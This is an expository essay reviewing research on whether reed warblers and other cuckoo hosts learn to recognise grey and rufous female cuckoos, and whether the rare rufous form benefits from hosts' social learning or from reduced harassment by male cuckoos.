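The other answer came from a second round of tests in 2011, at one of the woodland sites, where cuckoos had failed to breed that year and the year before. All three females that had lived there when cuckoos were breeding gave the whining call that fairy-wrens use against cuckoos. Only 2 of 12 females with no known experience of cuckoos did so. All 15 faced the same current risk, so that cannot explain the difference. However, three birds is a very small sample, and they were older than most of the others. Age might make a female bolder regardless of what she has learned.

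The fairy-wrens also seem to apply what they learn to more than one species of cuckoo. Where Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos bred, the fairy-wrens mobbed a shining bronze-cuckoo, which the team used because they had no Horsfield's specimen. The two species look alike, so this is only modest evidence that the fairy-wrens generalise.

None of this shows how fairy-wrens learn. They might learn by meeting cuckoos themselves. *Superb fairy-wrens recognise an adult cuckoo … with some help* describes an experiment by Feeney and Naomi Langmore that tested whether watching others is enough. Bronze-cuckoos are migrants, and fairy-wrens keep breeding for a while after the cuckoos leave. Feeney and Langmore put coloured leg bands on young fairy-wrens that hatched after the cuckoos had left in late 2011. They tested 11 of them before the cuckoos came back in 2012, so these birds could not have seen a live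 cuckoo.

Feeney and Langmore tested each young bird in three steps. They first pulled a cloth off a caged cuckoo dummy when the bird was alone near a finished nest. They then showed the dummy to the bird's whole group, including its experienced companions, and finally to the young bird alone again. They repeated all three steps with a honeyeater.

In the first step, no bird gave an alarm call or behaved aggressively. One hopped up to the cage, then went and sat on its nest. In the second step, the experienced birds attacked the cuckoo vigorously. In the third, the young birds gave whining and mobbing calls and attacked it too, while their response to the honeyeater had not changed. Feeney and Langmore describe this as the first direct evidence that naive hosts can learn from others to identify a brood parasite, in an abstract reprinted in *Study shows fairy-wrens learn to drive off cuckoos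 from their neighbors* (Yirka, 2013).

The young birds were probably silent because they did not recognise the cuckoo, rather than because they recognised it but saw no danger until their companions reacted. In the 2011 tests, experienced females called at a cuckoo even after two seasons without breeding cuckoos, so a low risk does not seem to silence a fairy-wren that recognises one.

The evidence that hosts learn to recognise cuckoos is therefore good for fairy-wrens but weaker for reed warblers. Fairy-wrens can learn what a cuckoo is by watching others, but they live in family groups with experienced adults always nearby, and their cuckoos don't look like hawks. Reed warblers might inherit more knowledge of cuckoos than fairy-wrens do, or less. The direct way to find out would be to test young reed warblers that have never seen a cuckoo.

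### Why didn't the warblers learn to attack parrots?

The reed warblers in Davies and Welbergen's study did not learn to attack parrots from their neighbours, but blackbirds and crows have learned to attack things that their species could not have evolved to fear.

*Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978) describes experiments in which captive European blackbirds saw another blackbird mobbing while they were looking at an unfamiliar, harmless bird. They began to mob the harmless bird, and still did so when they later met it without another blackbird mobbing. The habit could pass along a chain of at least six birds. In *The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing*, Curio, Ernst and Vieth (1978) report that the blackbirds came to mob the harmless bird about as strongly as they mobbed a real predator. They also learned to mob an artificial object of similar size, but less strongly.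 Aplin and colleagues identify this object as a plastic bottle.

American crows learned to recognise something even more arbitrary, a distinctive mask worn by people who had caught some of them. The birds afterwards scolded anyone who wore it. *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*, a review, reports that five years later crows still scolded this mask more than a neutral one, and that the number of birds scolding had grown. Some of these birds had never been caught and were alone when they scolded, so they were not just joining in with others. They might have watched the captures, but *When to mob?* notes that crows that were not there at the time also gave alarm calls.

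The review also describes a similar experiment in which jackdaws learned from the sound of other jackdaws scolding. Jackdaws that had heard scolding while they saw a masked person later hurried back to their nest boxes when they saw the same mask again. They did not have to see another jackdaw respond to the mask.

Reed warblers may be predisposed to learn about some enemies and not others, which would explain the contrast. The University of Cambridge announcement described them as primed to learn defences only against true threats. Aplin and colleagues cite the parrot and the plastic bottle as signs that social learning sharpens biases birds already have. This predisposition would keep warblers from wasting effort on harmless birds when a neighbour attacked one by mistake.

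The parrot result looks like the best evidence that reed warblers are predisposed to learn about cuckoos, but it fits equally well with very little learning. The warblers may already recognise cuckoos and only update their estimate of the risk. Watching neighbours mob a cuckoo would then alert them that a known enemy was nearby. Watching neighbours mob a parrot would give them no information about cuckoos, and they would have no existing response to parrots to strengthen.

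The experiments also differ too much for a direct comparison. The blackbirds were captive and watched another bird mob strongly, while the warblers were free to leave and may have seen neighbours that were not much bothered by a parrot. Crows had years to learn about the mask, and the people who wore it really did catch crows. A reed warbler might learn to attack parrots if it saw its neighbours do so all summer. The blackbirds' weaker response to the bottle is better evidence for a bias, because Curio and colleagues trained them on both objects under identical conditions.

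If such a bias makes reed warblers learn readily about anything shaped like a cuckoo, those that see their neighbours mob rufous females should soon learn to recognise these females too. Rufous colouring would then protect a female cuckoo only while few warblers had seen others attack a rufous one.

The fairy-wren experiment cannot show whether young birds are biased towards learning to attack cuckoos rather than harmless birds. The experienced fairy-wrens attacked the cuckoo but not the honeyeater, so the young birds never saw others mob a harmless bird, and they might have learned to attack the honeyeater if they had. The honeyeater control does rule out an effect of seeing the same dummy repeatedly.

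### Watching others or being parasitised

A warbler could also learn from its own experience, becoming more aggressive after a cuckoo has laid in its nest. Campobello and Sealy (2011), in *Use of social over personal information enhances nest defense*, compared this with learning from others. They used stuffed birds, playback and changes to the clutch to expose reed warblers to either social cues or simulated parasitism. Social cues increased the defences that the warblers direct specifically at cuckoos, but neither natural nor simulated parasitism changed how strongly they defended the nest.

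Campobello's (2008) doctoral thesis, *A Comparative Approach to the Study of Avian Nest Defence*, reports experiments of this kind on reed warblers at Tomina in Italy. Several responses differed significantly between the 66 tests before the social lesson and the 28 after it. No response differed significantly between the 39 tests before simulated parasitism and the 32 after it. This does not prove that parasitism has no effect, but the samples are not obviously too small to detect one, given that 28 tests after the social lesson were enough to detect differences. The drop from 66 tests to 28 is more of a concern, because if the nests that failed or dropped out belonged to weaker defenders, the remaining pairs would have looked more aggressive even without learning anything.

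Being parasitised might teach a warbler so little because a cuckoo lays in seconds, often while the hosts are away. A pair that finds a strange egg does not learn from it what the parasite looks like. Watching a neighbour mob a cuckoo, however, shows a warbler which bird to attack. Thorogood and Davies also mention the effort of keeping watch for such a brief visit.

Campobello found the opposite pattern in the yellow warbler, a North American host of the brown-headed cowbird. Yellow warblers changed how they defended their nests slightly after simulated parasitism and clearly after losing an egg. They did not change their defence after a social lesson, in which other yellow warblers seemed to give the call that the species uses specifically against cowbirds.

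Campobello's explanation is that learning from others helps when the danger is steady, because what the neighbours know remains true. When the danger changes suddenly, that knowledge may be out of date, and a bird does better to rely on its own experience. The Italian reed warblers did face similar levels of parasitism and nest predation throughout the study, while predation on yellow warbler nests in Canada rose in the second year. But parasitism of the yellow warblers was about the same in both years, so the threat that changed was not the one the social learning concerned. Two species and a few seasons are also too little to establish a general rule.

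The yellow warblers' call may be a simpler explanation. A yellow warbler that hears it hurries back to its own nest and tries to block the cowbird, so it has less chance than a reed warbler to go and see what alarmed its neighbour.

Reed warblers readily mob cuckoos when parasitism is common, and their own encounters with cuckoos probably contribute to this. Thorogood and Davies found that to reject eggs, pairs needed information from both a cuckoo at their own nest and one at a neighbour's. Other species may depend more on personal experience. Aplin and colleagues describe houbara bustards, large ground-living birds, in which alarm calls paired with a predator had a lasting effect only if the bustards had also faced a live fox.

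### A call for brood parasites

A call that identified an intruder as a brood parasite could in principle warn other birds about a cuckoo whatever its colour. Many hosts appear to have such a call. Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues (2025), in *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds*, found that 21 species in Australia, Asia, Africa and elsewhere make a similar whining sound at their brood parasites. The last common ancestor of these birds lived about 53 million years ago.

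The team took 43 acoustic measurements from the calls of three species already known to whine at cuckoos, and worked out which combination best separated whining calls from ordinary alarm calls. This rule correctly classified 59 of 60 whining calls and all 57 alarm calls. The team then applied it to 23 more host species. In all but one, the rule classed most of the calls given at parasites as whining, although in four species these calls were not clearly different from the birds' alarm calls at predators.

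Fairy-wrens give the whining call mainly at cuckoos. Groups that met a cuckoo dummy gave an average of 459 whining calls in five minutes, compared with no more than 51 for any predator or harmless bird. White-browed scrubwrens, another Australian host, gave 214 at a cuckoo and no more than 8 at anything else. When the team played the call from a speaker, fairy-wrens and scrubwrens mostly came within two metres of the speaker, closer than would be safe if a predator were there.

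Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues conclude that birds have to learn when to give the call but respond to it without learning. In the experiment with young fairy-wrens, the birds did not whine at a cuckoo until they had watched others do so. The response appears to be inborn, since birds in Australia approached the whining of Chinese species as readily as their own, and birds in China did the same with Australian calls.

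The evidence for an inborn response is weaker than the evidence for a learned one. All the birds in that comparison lived alongside species that whine, so they could have learned to respond to a local call and then responded to the similar foreign one. North America is a better place to test this, because the call does not occur there. Birds of several species approached a fairy-wren's whining about as often as a yellow warbler's ordinary alarm call. This shows that the sound attracts birds that have never heard it, but not that it attracts them more than other alarms do. Yellow warblers responded no differently to any of the calls, including a harmless thrush's song, so we can infer little from their behaviour.

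If the response is inborn, it would help young hosts learn, because a fairy-wren that knows nothing about cuckoos would still hurry towards the whining and see the cuckoo at close range while its companions attacked. But an inborn response would not explain how the first bird in a population comes to recognise a cuckoo, a question Feeney raised after the 2013 experiment. Ruello, Sealy and Campobello (2026), in *Heterospecifics removing eggs*, write that researchers still don't know how hosts form the mental associations behind defences against particular threats.

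The great reed warbler and the Oriental reed warbler were among the four species without a distinct call for brood parasites. The team did not analyse the reed warbler's calls, but the earlier playback work suggests that its rasps show only how urgent a threat is. A reed warbler that hears rasping has to rely on what it sees when it arrives, whereas a fairy-wren that hears whining could learn that a brood parasite is near, whatever the parasite looks like.

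## Does a warning about one colour carry over to the other?

When a reed warbler goes to see what its neighbours are mobbing, it sees a cuckoo of one colour. In *Cuckoos Combat Socially Transmitted Defenses of Reed Warbler Hosts with a Plumage Polymorphism* (*Science*, August 2012), Thorogood and Davies tested whether this also makes the warbler more likely to mob a cuckoo of the other colour.

### The two-colour experiment

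The experiment extended Davies and Welbergen's earlier one with a cuckoo and a parrot. According to the University of Cambridge announcement, the researchers placed grey or rufous cuckoo dummies at neighbouring nests, where the focal pair could watch the neighbours mob them. They then measured how this changed the pair's response to a grey cuckoo, a rufous cuckoo and a sparrowhawk at its own nest. Trnka and Grim report that two hours passed between one dummy and the next. In their mobbing tests at Wicken Fen from 2009 to 2012, Thorogood and Davies used wooden cuckoos instead of stuffed ones, and *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that warblers responded the same way to both.

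After watching their neighbours mob a cuckoo, the warblers mobbed more strongly at their own nests, but only when the cuckoo there was the same colour.

| What the neighbours mobbed | Focal pair's mobbing of a grey cuckoo | Focal pair's mobbing of a rufous cuckoo | Focal pair's mobbing of a sparrowhawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cuckoo | Increased | No change | No increase |
| Rufous cuckoo | No change | Increased | No increase |

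The researchers tested whether warblers learned from seeing neighbours mob each colour. If they had only shown neighbours mobbing grey cuckoos, the lack of change in the response to rufous ones might have meant that warblers cannot learn about rufous cuckoos at all. Repeated exposure to the dummies cannot explain the increases in response, because it should have changed the response to both colours, whichever one the neighbours had mobbed.

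Showing that mobbing did not change is harder than showing that it increased, because reed warblers differ greatly in how strongly they mob, and a small carry-over from one colour to the other could go unnoticed. The 2012 hypothesis could be right even with a small carry-over, since a rufous female would still benefit if a warning about grey cuckoos made warblers only slightly readier to attack her.

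The dummies also made recognition easy, because a warbler that had watched its neighbours mob a painted rufous dummy later saw a very similar one at its own nest. Living rufous females vary in shade, so a warning about one may not fully carry over even to another rufous female.

### Did the warblers learn something new?

Warblers may learn from their neighbours or only be reminded of what they already know. The increased mobbing of rufous cuckoos is better evidence of learning than the increased mobbing of grey ones, because rufous females are so rare in England that few of the warblers can have met one, and a warbler cannot be reminded of a bird it has never seen. Trnka and Grim base their figure of 1% for rufous females on 20 years of records, with about ten female cuckoos a year, in which a single rufous female appeared in two of the years.

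The evidence is not conclusive, because the warblers may have seen rufous plumage on young cuckoos. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *Common cuckoo females may escape male sexual harassment by color polymorphism* that this plumage is more common in juveniles of both sexes than in adult females.

The warblers also responded to rufous cuckoos. Trnka and Grim report that 50% of the English pairs called at the grey dummy and 38% at the rufous one. Hardly any of these pairs had met a rufous cuckoo, and reed warblers rarely mob a wooden parrot of similar size, so 38% is high unless learning about rufous cuckoos had raised it. The warblers may respond to the cuckoo's shape, or extend some of their knowledge of grey cuckoos to rufous ones. The extra aggression that comes from watching neighbours does not seem to carry over. The University of Cambridge therefore overstates the case in its announcement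 when it says that the less common form is more likely to "lay undetected".

### What the sparrowhawk adds

In the 2009 experiment, warblers that had watched their neighbours did not become more aggressive towards the parrot, so watching does not make them more aggressive towards everything. The sparrowhawk is a stricter test because it looks like a grey cuckoo. If warblers had learned to attack any grey, barred bird, those that had watched neighbours mob a grey cuckoo should also have mobbed the hawk more.

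The warblers' response to the hawk also helps show whether they learn to recognise cuckoos or only come to expect more of them. As in the earlier example with invented numbers, a warbler that expects more cuckoos is more likely to take either bird for one. If warblers mob in proportion to how likely they think a cuckoo is, and had only come to expect more cuckoos, they should have mobbed both birds more. They did not mob the hawk more, which suggests that they had become better at telling the two apart.

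But a warbler that mobs only when it judges a bird more likely to be a cuckoo than a hawk could give the same result without having learned to tell the two apart. Its estimate of the chance that it was seeing a cuckoo could rise for both birds but pass 50% only for the cuckoo. A warbler might also become more suspicious that the hawk was a cuckoo and still keep its distance, because mistaking a hawk for a cuckoo could kill it.

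The two colours raise a similar difficulty. Moskát and colleagues report that each female cuckoo lays within her own area, which she defends at least to some degree. A warbler that sees a grey female at a neighbour's nest therefore has good reason to expect the same female at its own, but no reason to expect a rufous one. It might increase its response only to grey, even if it could recognise both colours. But this could explain the results at Wicken Fen only if the warblers there recognise rufous cuckoos with almost no experience of them.

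### From colour-specific learning to an advantage for the rarer colour

Thorogood and Davies concluded that this kind of learning favours whichever colour is rarer. If most cuckoos are grey, warblers mob grey cuckoos more often, and more of their neighbours learn to attack that colour. Fewer pairs are on the alert for a rufous female, so she should be able to lay in more nests. As rufous females become more common, more warblers learn from their neighbours to mob them, and the advantage shrinks.

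Suppose ten female cuckoos use a fen, and each pair of warblers has a 5% chance of having watched neighbours mob any particular female. If nine of the females are grey, the chance that a pair has seen none of them mobbed is 0.95⁹, or 63%. The other 37% of pairs are on the alert for grey cuckoos. Suppose also that a female lays in 80% of the nests she tries if the owners are not alert to her colour, and in 50% if they are. A grey female then succeeds at 0.63 × 80% + 0.37 × 50% = 69% of nests.

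| Females on the fen | Pairs alert to grey | Pairs alert to rufous | Success of a grey female | Success of a rufous female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 grey, 1 rufous | 37% | 5% | 69% | 79% |
| 5 grey, 5 rufous | 23% | 23% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 grey, 9 rufous | 5% | 37% | 79% | 69% |

The rarer colour does about 14% better, whichever it is, and neither has an advantage when they are equally common, a pattern known as negative frequency-dependent selection.

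The experiment tested only one part of this argument, that warblers mob a colour more strongly after watching their neighbours mob it. Thorogood and Davies inferred that more pairs are alert to the more common colour and that rufous females lay in more nests as a result, but they did not measure the laying success of either form. The evidence that mobbing prevents laying is mostly correlational. The best evidence that daughters inherit their mother's colour came 12 years later, from Merondun and colleagues. Thorogood and Davies nevertheless state in their abstract, quoted by the birding blog 10,000 Birds, that social information "selects for a cuckoo plumage polymorphism".

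The argument also depends on how many times a warbler needs to see its neighbours mob a cuckoo to learn from it. The results cover which colour the neighbours mobbed, but not how often they mobbed it. If seeing it once has as much effect as seeing it nine times, a rare form keeps its advantage only until most pairs have seen it mobbed once. If the effect builds up each time, the rare form benefits for longer.

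Whether a colour is rare also depends on the area. Reed warblers learn from pairs a few dozen metres away, so a pair's alertness depends on which female cuckoos visit that stretch of reeds, not on how many rufous females there are in England. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that some females at Wicken Fen lay in well-defined territories. If a rufous female had a stretch of reeds to herself, the warblers there would learn only about rufous cuckoos, and being rare elsewhere would not help her. Her colour would be an advantage mainly where she shared hosts with grey females or had only recently arrived. Moskát and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how territorial female cuckoos are, and that laying areas sometimes overlap.

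A reader of 10,000 Birds asked why cuckoos have not evolved more than two colours if warblers learn like this. A third colour would be new to almost every host. The blogger suspected that plumage development limits which colours can arise.

### Why are rufous females so rare in England?

If the rarer colour has an advantage, rufous females should become more common until the advantage disappears. In a commentary published alongside the experiment, *How Did the Cuckoo Get Its Polymorphic Plumage?*, Lindström and Mappes (2012) pointed out that this did not seem to be happening in the United Kingdom. Trnka and Grim found no evidence of a change in either the United Kingdom or the Czech Republic over the previous 10 to 20 years.

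Twenty years may be too short to see a change in the share of rufous females. Merondun and colleagues assume a generation time of 2.76 years for cuckoos, which makes 20 years about seven generations. In the example above, a rufous female does about 17% better than a grey one when almost all females are grey. At that rate, the rufous share would rise from 1% to only about 3% in 20 years. Observers who saw ten females a year would go from seeing a rufous one about once in ten years to about once in three, which would be easy to miss.

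But with the same advantage, the rufous share would pass 40% in little more than a century, and the two colours are far older than that. It is harder to explain why rufous females did not become common in England long ago.

Looking like a sparrowhawk may be too useful there. Lindström and Mappes suggested that rufous females might be less convincing as predators. Some ornithologists think these females resemble kestrels, small falcons that eat mainly voles and so frighten warblers less. Trnka and Grim mention the idea that the better disguise depends on which bird of prey is more common locally, but conclude from their own results that this has little influence on the balance between the colours.

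Their comparison of four sites fits the idea better than that conclusion suggests. Rufous females were rarest at the English and Czech sites, which had sparrowhawks, and most common at the Slovak and Hungarian sites, which had none. This is weak evidence, because with only four sites, the two without sparrowhawks would have the two highest shares of rufous females one time in six by chance. The Slovak and Hungarian sites are also only about 90 kilometres apart, so their cuckoos may be similar for other reasons.

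Rufous females might also have a disadvantage that doesn't depend on how rare they are. Lindström and Mappes suggested a physiological or reproductive one, and Moskát and colleagues mention the resources needed to make different pigments. In the example, if this disadvantage meant that rufous females raised 15% fewer young, they would lose their entire advantage and the form would die out. If they raised 12% fewer, they would settle at about 10% of the population. To keep them at 1% or 2%, the disadvantage would have to be between about 14.5% and 15%. A fixed disadvantage can therefore easily explain why a form is absent, but it would keep the form present and this rare only by coincidence. Occasional rufous females arriving from elsewhere would be a simpler explanation for the English records.

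Lee and colleagues propose that rufous plumage has a fixed disadvantage and a benefit that does not depend on hosts. They argue that rufous females look like juveniles, so males harass them less. In their experiment in South Korea, males tried to mate almost twice as often with a grey dummy as with a rufous one. Lee and colleagues suggest that looking like a juvenile may also have disadvantages, such as a lower rank among females competing for host nests. Rufous plumage would then be a net benefit only where males harass females a great deal, which could depend on the density of cuckoos, the ratio of males to females and how open the habitat is.

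This could explain the difference between England, where cuckoos have declined, and Hungary, where Moskát and colleagues report cuckoo eggs in about half of great reed warbler nests. But hosts that meet more cuckoos also have more chances to watch their neighbours mob them, so learning by hosts could also give rufous females a larger benefit in Hungary. We cannot tell from the density of cuckoos which explanation is right.

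Trnka and Grim note that the present balance may also reflect earlier conditions to which cuckoos have not yet adjusted. Moskát and colleagues add that each colour may hide a cuckoo better in a different habitat. They also note that if selection is weak, chance events such as the colonisation of a new area can keep a poorly suited form around for a long time.

Both colours are unlikely to have survived in the species as a whole by chance. Merondun and colleagues estimate that the two genetic lineages separated about a million years ago or more, long before the common cuckoo and its closest relative, the oriental cuckoo, split about 140,000 years ago. Both species still have both colours. The W chromosome also carries more variants at intermediate frequencies than the rest of the genome, a pattern that can arise when selection preserves two old lineages.

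Merondun and colleagues consider negative frequency-dependent selection the likely cause, but they rely partly on behavioural studies that include the 2012 experiment, so their conclusion does not independently support that experiment. The genetic evidence also cannot show whether hosts or male cuckoos are responsible. It does not require rufous females to do well everywhere, since the form could persist in central Europe even if it repeatedly died out in England.

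Lindström and Mappes suggested looking for the answer in places like Hungary. If a cuckoo's advantage comes from being rare, grey females should have it where rufous females outnumber them.

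## Do rufous cuckoos gain from being rare?

Rufous females are much more common in Slovakia and Hungary than in England, so researchers can compare how hosts treat the two colours in these places. If warblers learn mainly about the cuckoos they meet most often, they should attack grey cuckoos harder where most females are grey, and rufous cuckoos harder where most are rufous.

### Dummies of both colours

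In 2011 and 2012, Trnka and Grim worked at Slovak fishponds where grey female cuckoos were more common than rufous ones. They set a grey and a rufous dummy side by side at 18 great reed warbler nests. Thirteen pairs struck the grey dummy more, and the difference in strikes was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035).

In other tests they paired each cuckoo with a turtle dove. They subtracted strikes on the dove from strikes on the cuckoo to account for how readily warblers attack any bird near the nest. By this measure, grey cuckoos received about 1.7 times as much aggression as rufous ones. Grey females were also about 1.7 times as common, and Trnka and Grim suggest that warblers attack each colour in proportion to how often they meet it near their nests.

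The match between the two ratios is weak evidence for this. Without the subtraction, the first ratio falls to about 1.3. The second is based on only eight females, too few to establish the true ratio. The side-by-side test is better evidence that these warblers attack grey cuckoos harder, but with data from only one site, we cannot tell whether they do so because grey females are more common there.

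Trnka and Grim therefore compared their results with those from three other sites. The Czech and Hungarian figures come from earlier tests by one team, which used the same method in both countries.

| Site | Rufous share of females | Response to grey dummy | Response to rufous dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | about 1% | 50% of pairs called | 38% of pairs called |
| Czech Republic | 10% | 65% called, 17% struck | 79% called, 21% struck |
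| Slovakia | 40% | 13 of 18 pairs struck it more | – |
| Hungary | 60% | 93% called, 50% struck | 97% called, 73% struck |

For Slovakia, their own comparison lists 76 for grey and 24 for rufous. These add up to 100, so they seem to show how the response was split between two dummies, not how many pairs attacked each one. The table above gives the number of pairs instead.

Warblers responded more to the locally common colour at three of the four sites, as the rarity hypothesis predicts. But even if colour made no difference, chance would produce this pattern at three or more of four sites 31% of the time. At the Czech site, the warblers tended to respond more to the rare rufous form, though not significantly. This reversal may mean little, because the Czech warblers did not respond significantly more to either cuckoo than to a pigeon, which Trnka and Grim attribute to a low rate of parasitism.

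Trnka and Grim also suspect the earlier team's method of recording only whether a pair struck a dummy at all, because great reed warblers strike almost everything. When they recoded their own Slovak results in the same way, the difference between grey and rufous disappeared, because most pairs had hit both dummies at least once.

After the team subtracted responses to the pigeon, warblers were more aggressive towards rufous dummies at the Hungarian site than at the Czech one, but about equally aggressive towards grey dummies at both. Cuckoos parasitise far more nests at the Hungarian site, but this does not explain the difference by making warblers there fiercer in general, because they should then have attacked both colours harder. It is less clear why Hungarian warblers did not attack grey dummies less than Czech warblers did, given that only 40% of Hungarian female cuckoos are grey, compared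 with 90% of Czech ones. Perhaps cuckoos are so numerous in Hungary that a warbler there meets as many grey females as a Czech one does.

Adult males complicate any explanation based on familiarity because they are all grey. At Apaj, the Hungarian site, the territories of one to three males overlap each female's laying area, so grey cuckoos must outnumber rufous ones even though most females are rufous. If warblers attacked whichever colour they saw most, they should have attacked grey dummies more at Apaj, but if anything they attacked rufous ones more. Cuckoos near the nest may matter more to warblers than cuckoos calling from a poplar.

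None of these tests shows how the warblers came to treat the colours differently. They could have learned from their neighbours, as in the 2012 experiment at Wicken Fen, or from cuckoos at their own nests. Either kind of learning would make the common colour riskier for a cuckoo, so the rarity hypothesis does not depend on social learning alone.

### Do rufous females imitate kestrels?

The zoologist Paavo Voipio first suggested in 1953 that rufous females look like kestrels, as grey ones look like sparrowhawks. If he was right, a cuckoo could benefit from rufous plumage even where rufous females are common.

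Trnka and Grim showed pairs of great reed warblers a grey cuckoo beside a sparrowhawk, and 22 of 23 pairs struck the cuckoo more. When they showed a rufous cuckoo beside a kestrel, 14 of 20 pairs struck the kestrel more, but the overall difference in strikes was not significant. The warblers could therefore tell a grey cuckoo from a sparrowhawk but showed no clear sign of telling a rufous cuckoo from a kestrel.

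The rufous female gained little from what seems to be the better disguise, because the warblers also attacked kestrels vigorously. The test also cannot show whether the warblers mistook rufous cuckoos for kestrels or recognised both birds and tried to drive both away. Even if they did confuse the two, that would not mean the likeness evolved to deceive hosts, since brown, barred plumage could simply help both birds to hide.

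The difference in danger also does not explain why the warblers attacked rufous cuckoos less than grey ones. Rufous cuckoos resemble kestrels, which are less dangerous to a warbler than the sparrowhawks that grey cuckoos resemble. If that risk governed the warblers' behaviour, they should have attacked rufous cuckoos more. Sparrowhawks do not breed around the Slovak ponds, though, which may be why the warblers there had little fear of a hawk-like bird.

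Trnka, Trnka and Grim (2015) later tested this question in an experiment, described in *Do rufous common cuckoo females indeed mimic a predator?* Moskát, Hauber and colleagues (2020) report that the experiment rejected the idea that rufous plumage is an adaptation for imitating kestrels. If so, any advantage a rufous female has with hosts must come from their failure to recognise her as a cuckoo, which her rarity could explain.

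### Real cuckoos on film

Experiments with dummies can show which colour the warblers prefer to attack, but not whether a female cuckoo's colour helps her reach the nest, where she needs only a few seconds. The most direct evidence on this comes from a Czech team that filmed live females between 2020 and 2022.

The team worked at fishponds between Hodonín and Mutěnice, where rufous females are the rarer form. They placed one camera less than a metre from each great reed warbler nest and another four to ten metres away. They filmed most nests from the day the birds finished building until the end of laying. They counted a visit as successful if the cuckoo touched the nest, whether she laid an egg, took one or only looked in.

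According to *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism*, grey and rufous females did not differ significantly in how often they reached the nest. Hosts that were present were about equally likely to strike a female of either colour. These results count against the supposed advantages of looking like a hawk for grey females and of being rare for rufous ones.

The team also looked at whether rufous females benefit by escaping the hosts' attention. If warblers near the nest fail to recognise a rufous intruder, they may not come back, so a larger share of rufous females should appear in visits without hosts. The team found no evidence of this. The cuckoo reached the nest in all 29 visits with no host present, so colour could affect access only when at least one host was there.

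The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a large difference, because the number of visits was small. The data file has one row per visit, and its size, 6.22 kilobytes, allows about 120 rows at most. Excluding the 29 visits without hosts leaves at most about 90. If rufous females made 10% of these, in line with their share in the earlier Czech tests, they made about nine visits. If six of those nine succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

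In the earlier example with ten females on a fen, females of the rare colour got into 79% of nests and those of the common colour into 69%. Researchers would need about 300 visits by females of each colour to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The Czech films could have revealed a very large advantage for rufous females but could easily have missed one of this size.

Natural selection can also work with much smaller differences. If rufous females left 1% more daughters than grey ones, and kept that advantage, their share would rise from 1% to 10% in about 240 generations, or less than 700 years. No camera study could detect such a small advantage in nest visits, because it would need to record tens of thousands of visits. The films therefore cannot rule out an advantage that would matter over evolutionary time. But that is not evidence for the 2012 hypothesis, and the one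 direct comparison of living females doesn't support it either.

The films would also miss any cuckoo that warblers drove off several metres from the nest. Reeds sometimes blocked the more distant camera's view, so the team analysed only recordings from the camera at the nest. If warblers intercepted grey females early more often than rufous ones, the films would make grey females look more successful than they were.

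The measure of attack may also have hidden a difference. The team recorded only whether hosts struck the cuckoo, and this kind of scoring erased the difference between the colours in the Slovak dummy tests. Great reed warblers might still hit grey females harder. That would not affect the result for nest access, which matters more to a cuckoo than the number of blows she takes, provided she survives them.

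A female cuckoo does not always survive a visit to a host's nest. Trnka and Grim mention a rufous female found dead under a warbler's nest at their site, and other observers have recorded great reed warblers killing cuckoos. If hosts killed females of the common colour even slightly more often, the difference could matter a great deal, because a dead female lays no more eggs, but comparing nest visits would not reveal it.

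The benefit of a rare colour may depend most on the host. Great reed warblers are so large and fierce that looking like a hawk seems to help a cuckoo little at their nests, yet their attacks seldom stop her from laying. *Fast and furious* reports that female cuckoos avoided mobbing in 62% of cases, and that attacks prevented laying in only 11 cases beyond the 168 layings that the team filmed. If no host had recognised them, the females would have laid in only about 7% more nests. A rare colour can provide only part of that benefit, because some hosts will still recognise the cuckoo.

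Reed warblers are smaller and warier, and some pairs keep away from a grey cuckoo altogether. An unfamiliar colour might therefore make more difference at their nests, or it might make less if the warblers are more willing to approach a female that does not look like a hawk. We cannot tell which from the Czech films.

They also do not test the learning that Thorogood and Davies proposed. The team did not know which colours of cuckoo each pair's neighbours had mobbed, or whether the pair had watched. A pair of great reed warblers whose neighbours had recently fought off a rufous female would not be a fair test of whether rarity helps rufous cuckoos, even if rufous females were scarce across the whole fishpond area. To test the hypothesis with living cuckoos, researchers would have to film neighbouring nests at the same time and compare visits by cuckoos of a colour the neighbours had mobbed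 with visits by cuckoos of a colour they had not.

The dummy tests and the films are compatible. Where grey cuckoos are common, warblers may strike them somewhat harder, but the extra blows may rarely keep a cuckoo from the nest.

### Harassment by male cuckoos

Male cuckoos chase females, sometimes with two or more males after the same female, and the chases often end in mating. Lee and colleagues propose that males bother a rufous female less, which leaves her more time to find and watch nests.

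This proposal and the host hypothesis explain equally well why only females come in two colours. Males do not need to approach host nests, and other males looking for a mate do not harass them. Lee and colleagues add that males probably exert stronger selection than hosts, because males pursue every female, whereas hosts are often away when a cuckoo lays. This argument is fairly plausible for great reed warblers, since most cuckoos avoid being mobbed at their nests.

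The experiment took place on the South Korean island of Jeju, where rufous females are extremely rare. The researchers fixed a grey and a rufous printed decoy to perches five metres apart, played female calls from a speaker between them, and watched each of 33 males for 20 minutes after his first response. In seven control trials with a grey cuckoo decoy and a turtle dove decoy, the males always went to the cuckoo first, so they were not simply landing on whatever was nearest to the speaker.

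The males approached the two decoys about equally often, the grey one 185 times and the rufous one 192 times, but they tried to mate with the grey one nearly twice as often (*p* = 0.036). They showed no clear preference in which decoy they chose first or which they first tried to mate with.

The evidence is therefore weaker than "twice as many" makes it sound. The researchers compared the colours on four measures and found a significant difference on only one, the number of mating attempts. If colour had no effect and the measures were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result. But the measures overlap, and mating attempts best represent harassment, so the result deserves some weight. However, a decoy cannot flee or hide, and nobody knows how many eggs a real female loses because males pursue her. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this loss would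 be extremely difficult to measure.

They also use the result against the host hypothesis. If rufous females laid more successfully because they were rare, males should have evolved to prefer them, since their daughters would share the advantage, but the Korean males did not prefer them. This argument assumes that males gain by being choosy. A male cuckoo does not care for his young, so mating with a grey female need not reduce his chance of mating with a rufous one. Males may also have had little opportunity to evolve a preference for a colour that hardly occurs on the island.

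Rufous plumage could put males off in two ways, which would affect the balance between the colours differently. A rufous female may look like a juvenile, which is not worth pursuing. Or males may learn to recognise the common colour as that of a mate and be slower to pursue females of the rare colour, much as warblers may learn to recognise the common colour as that of an enemy.

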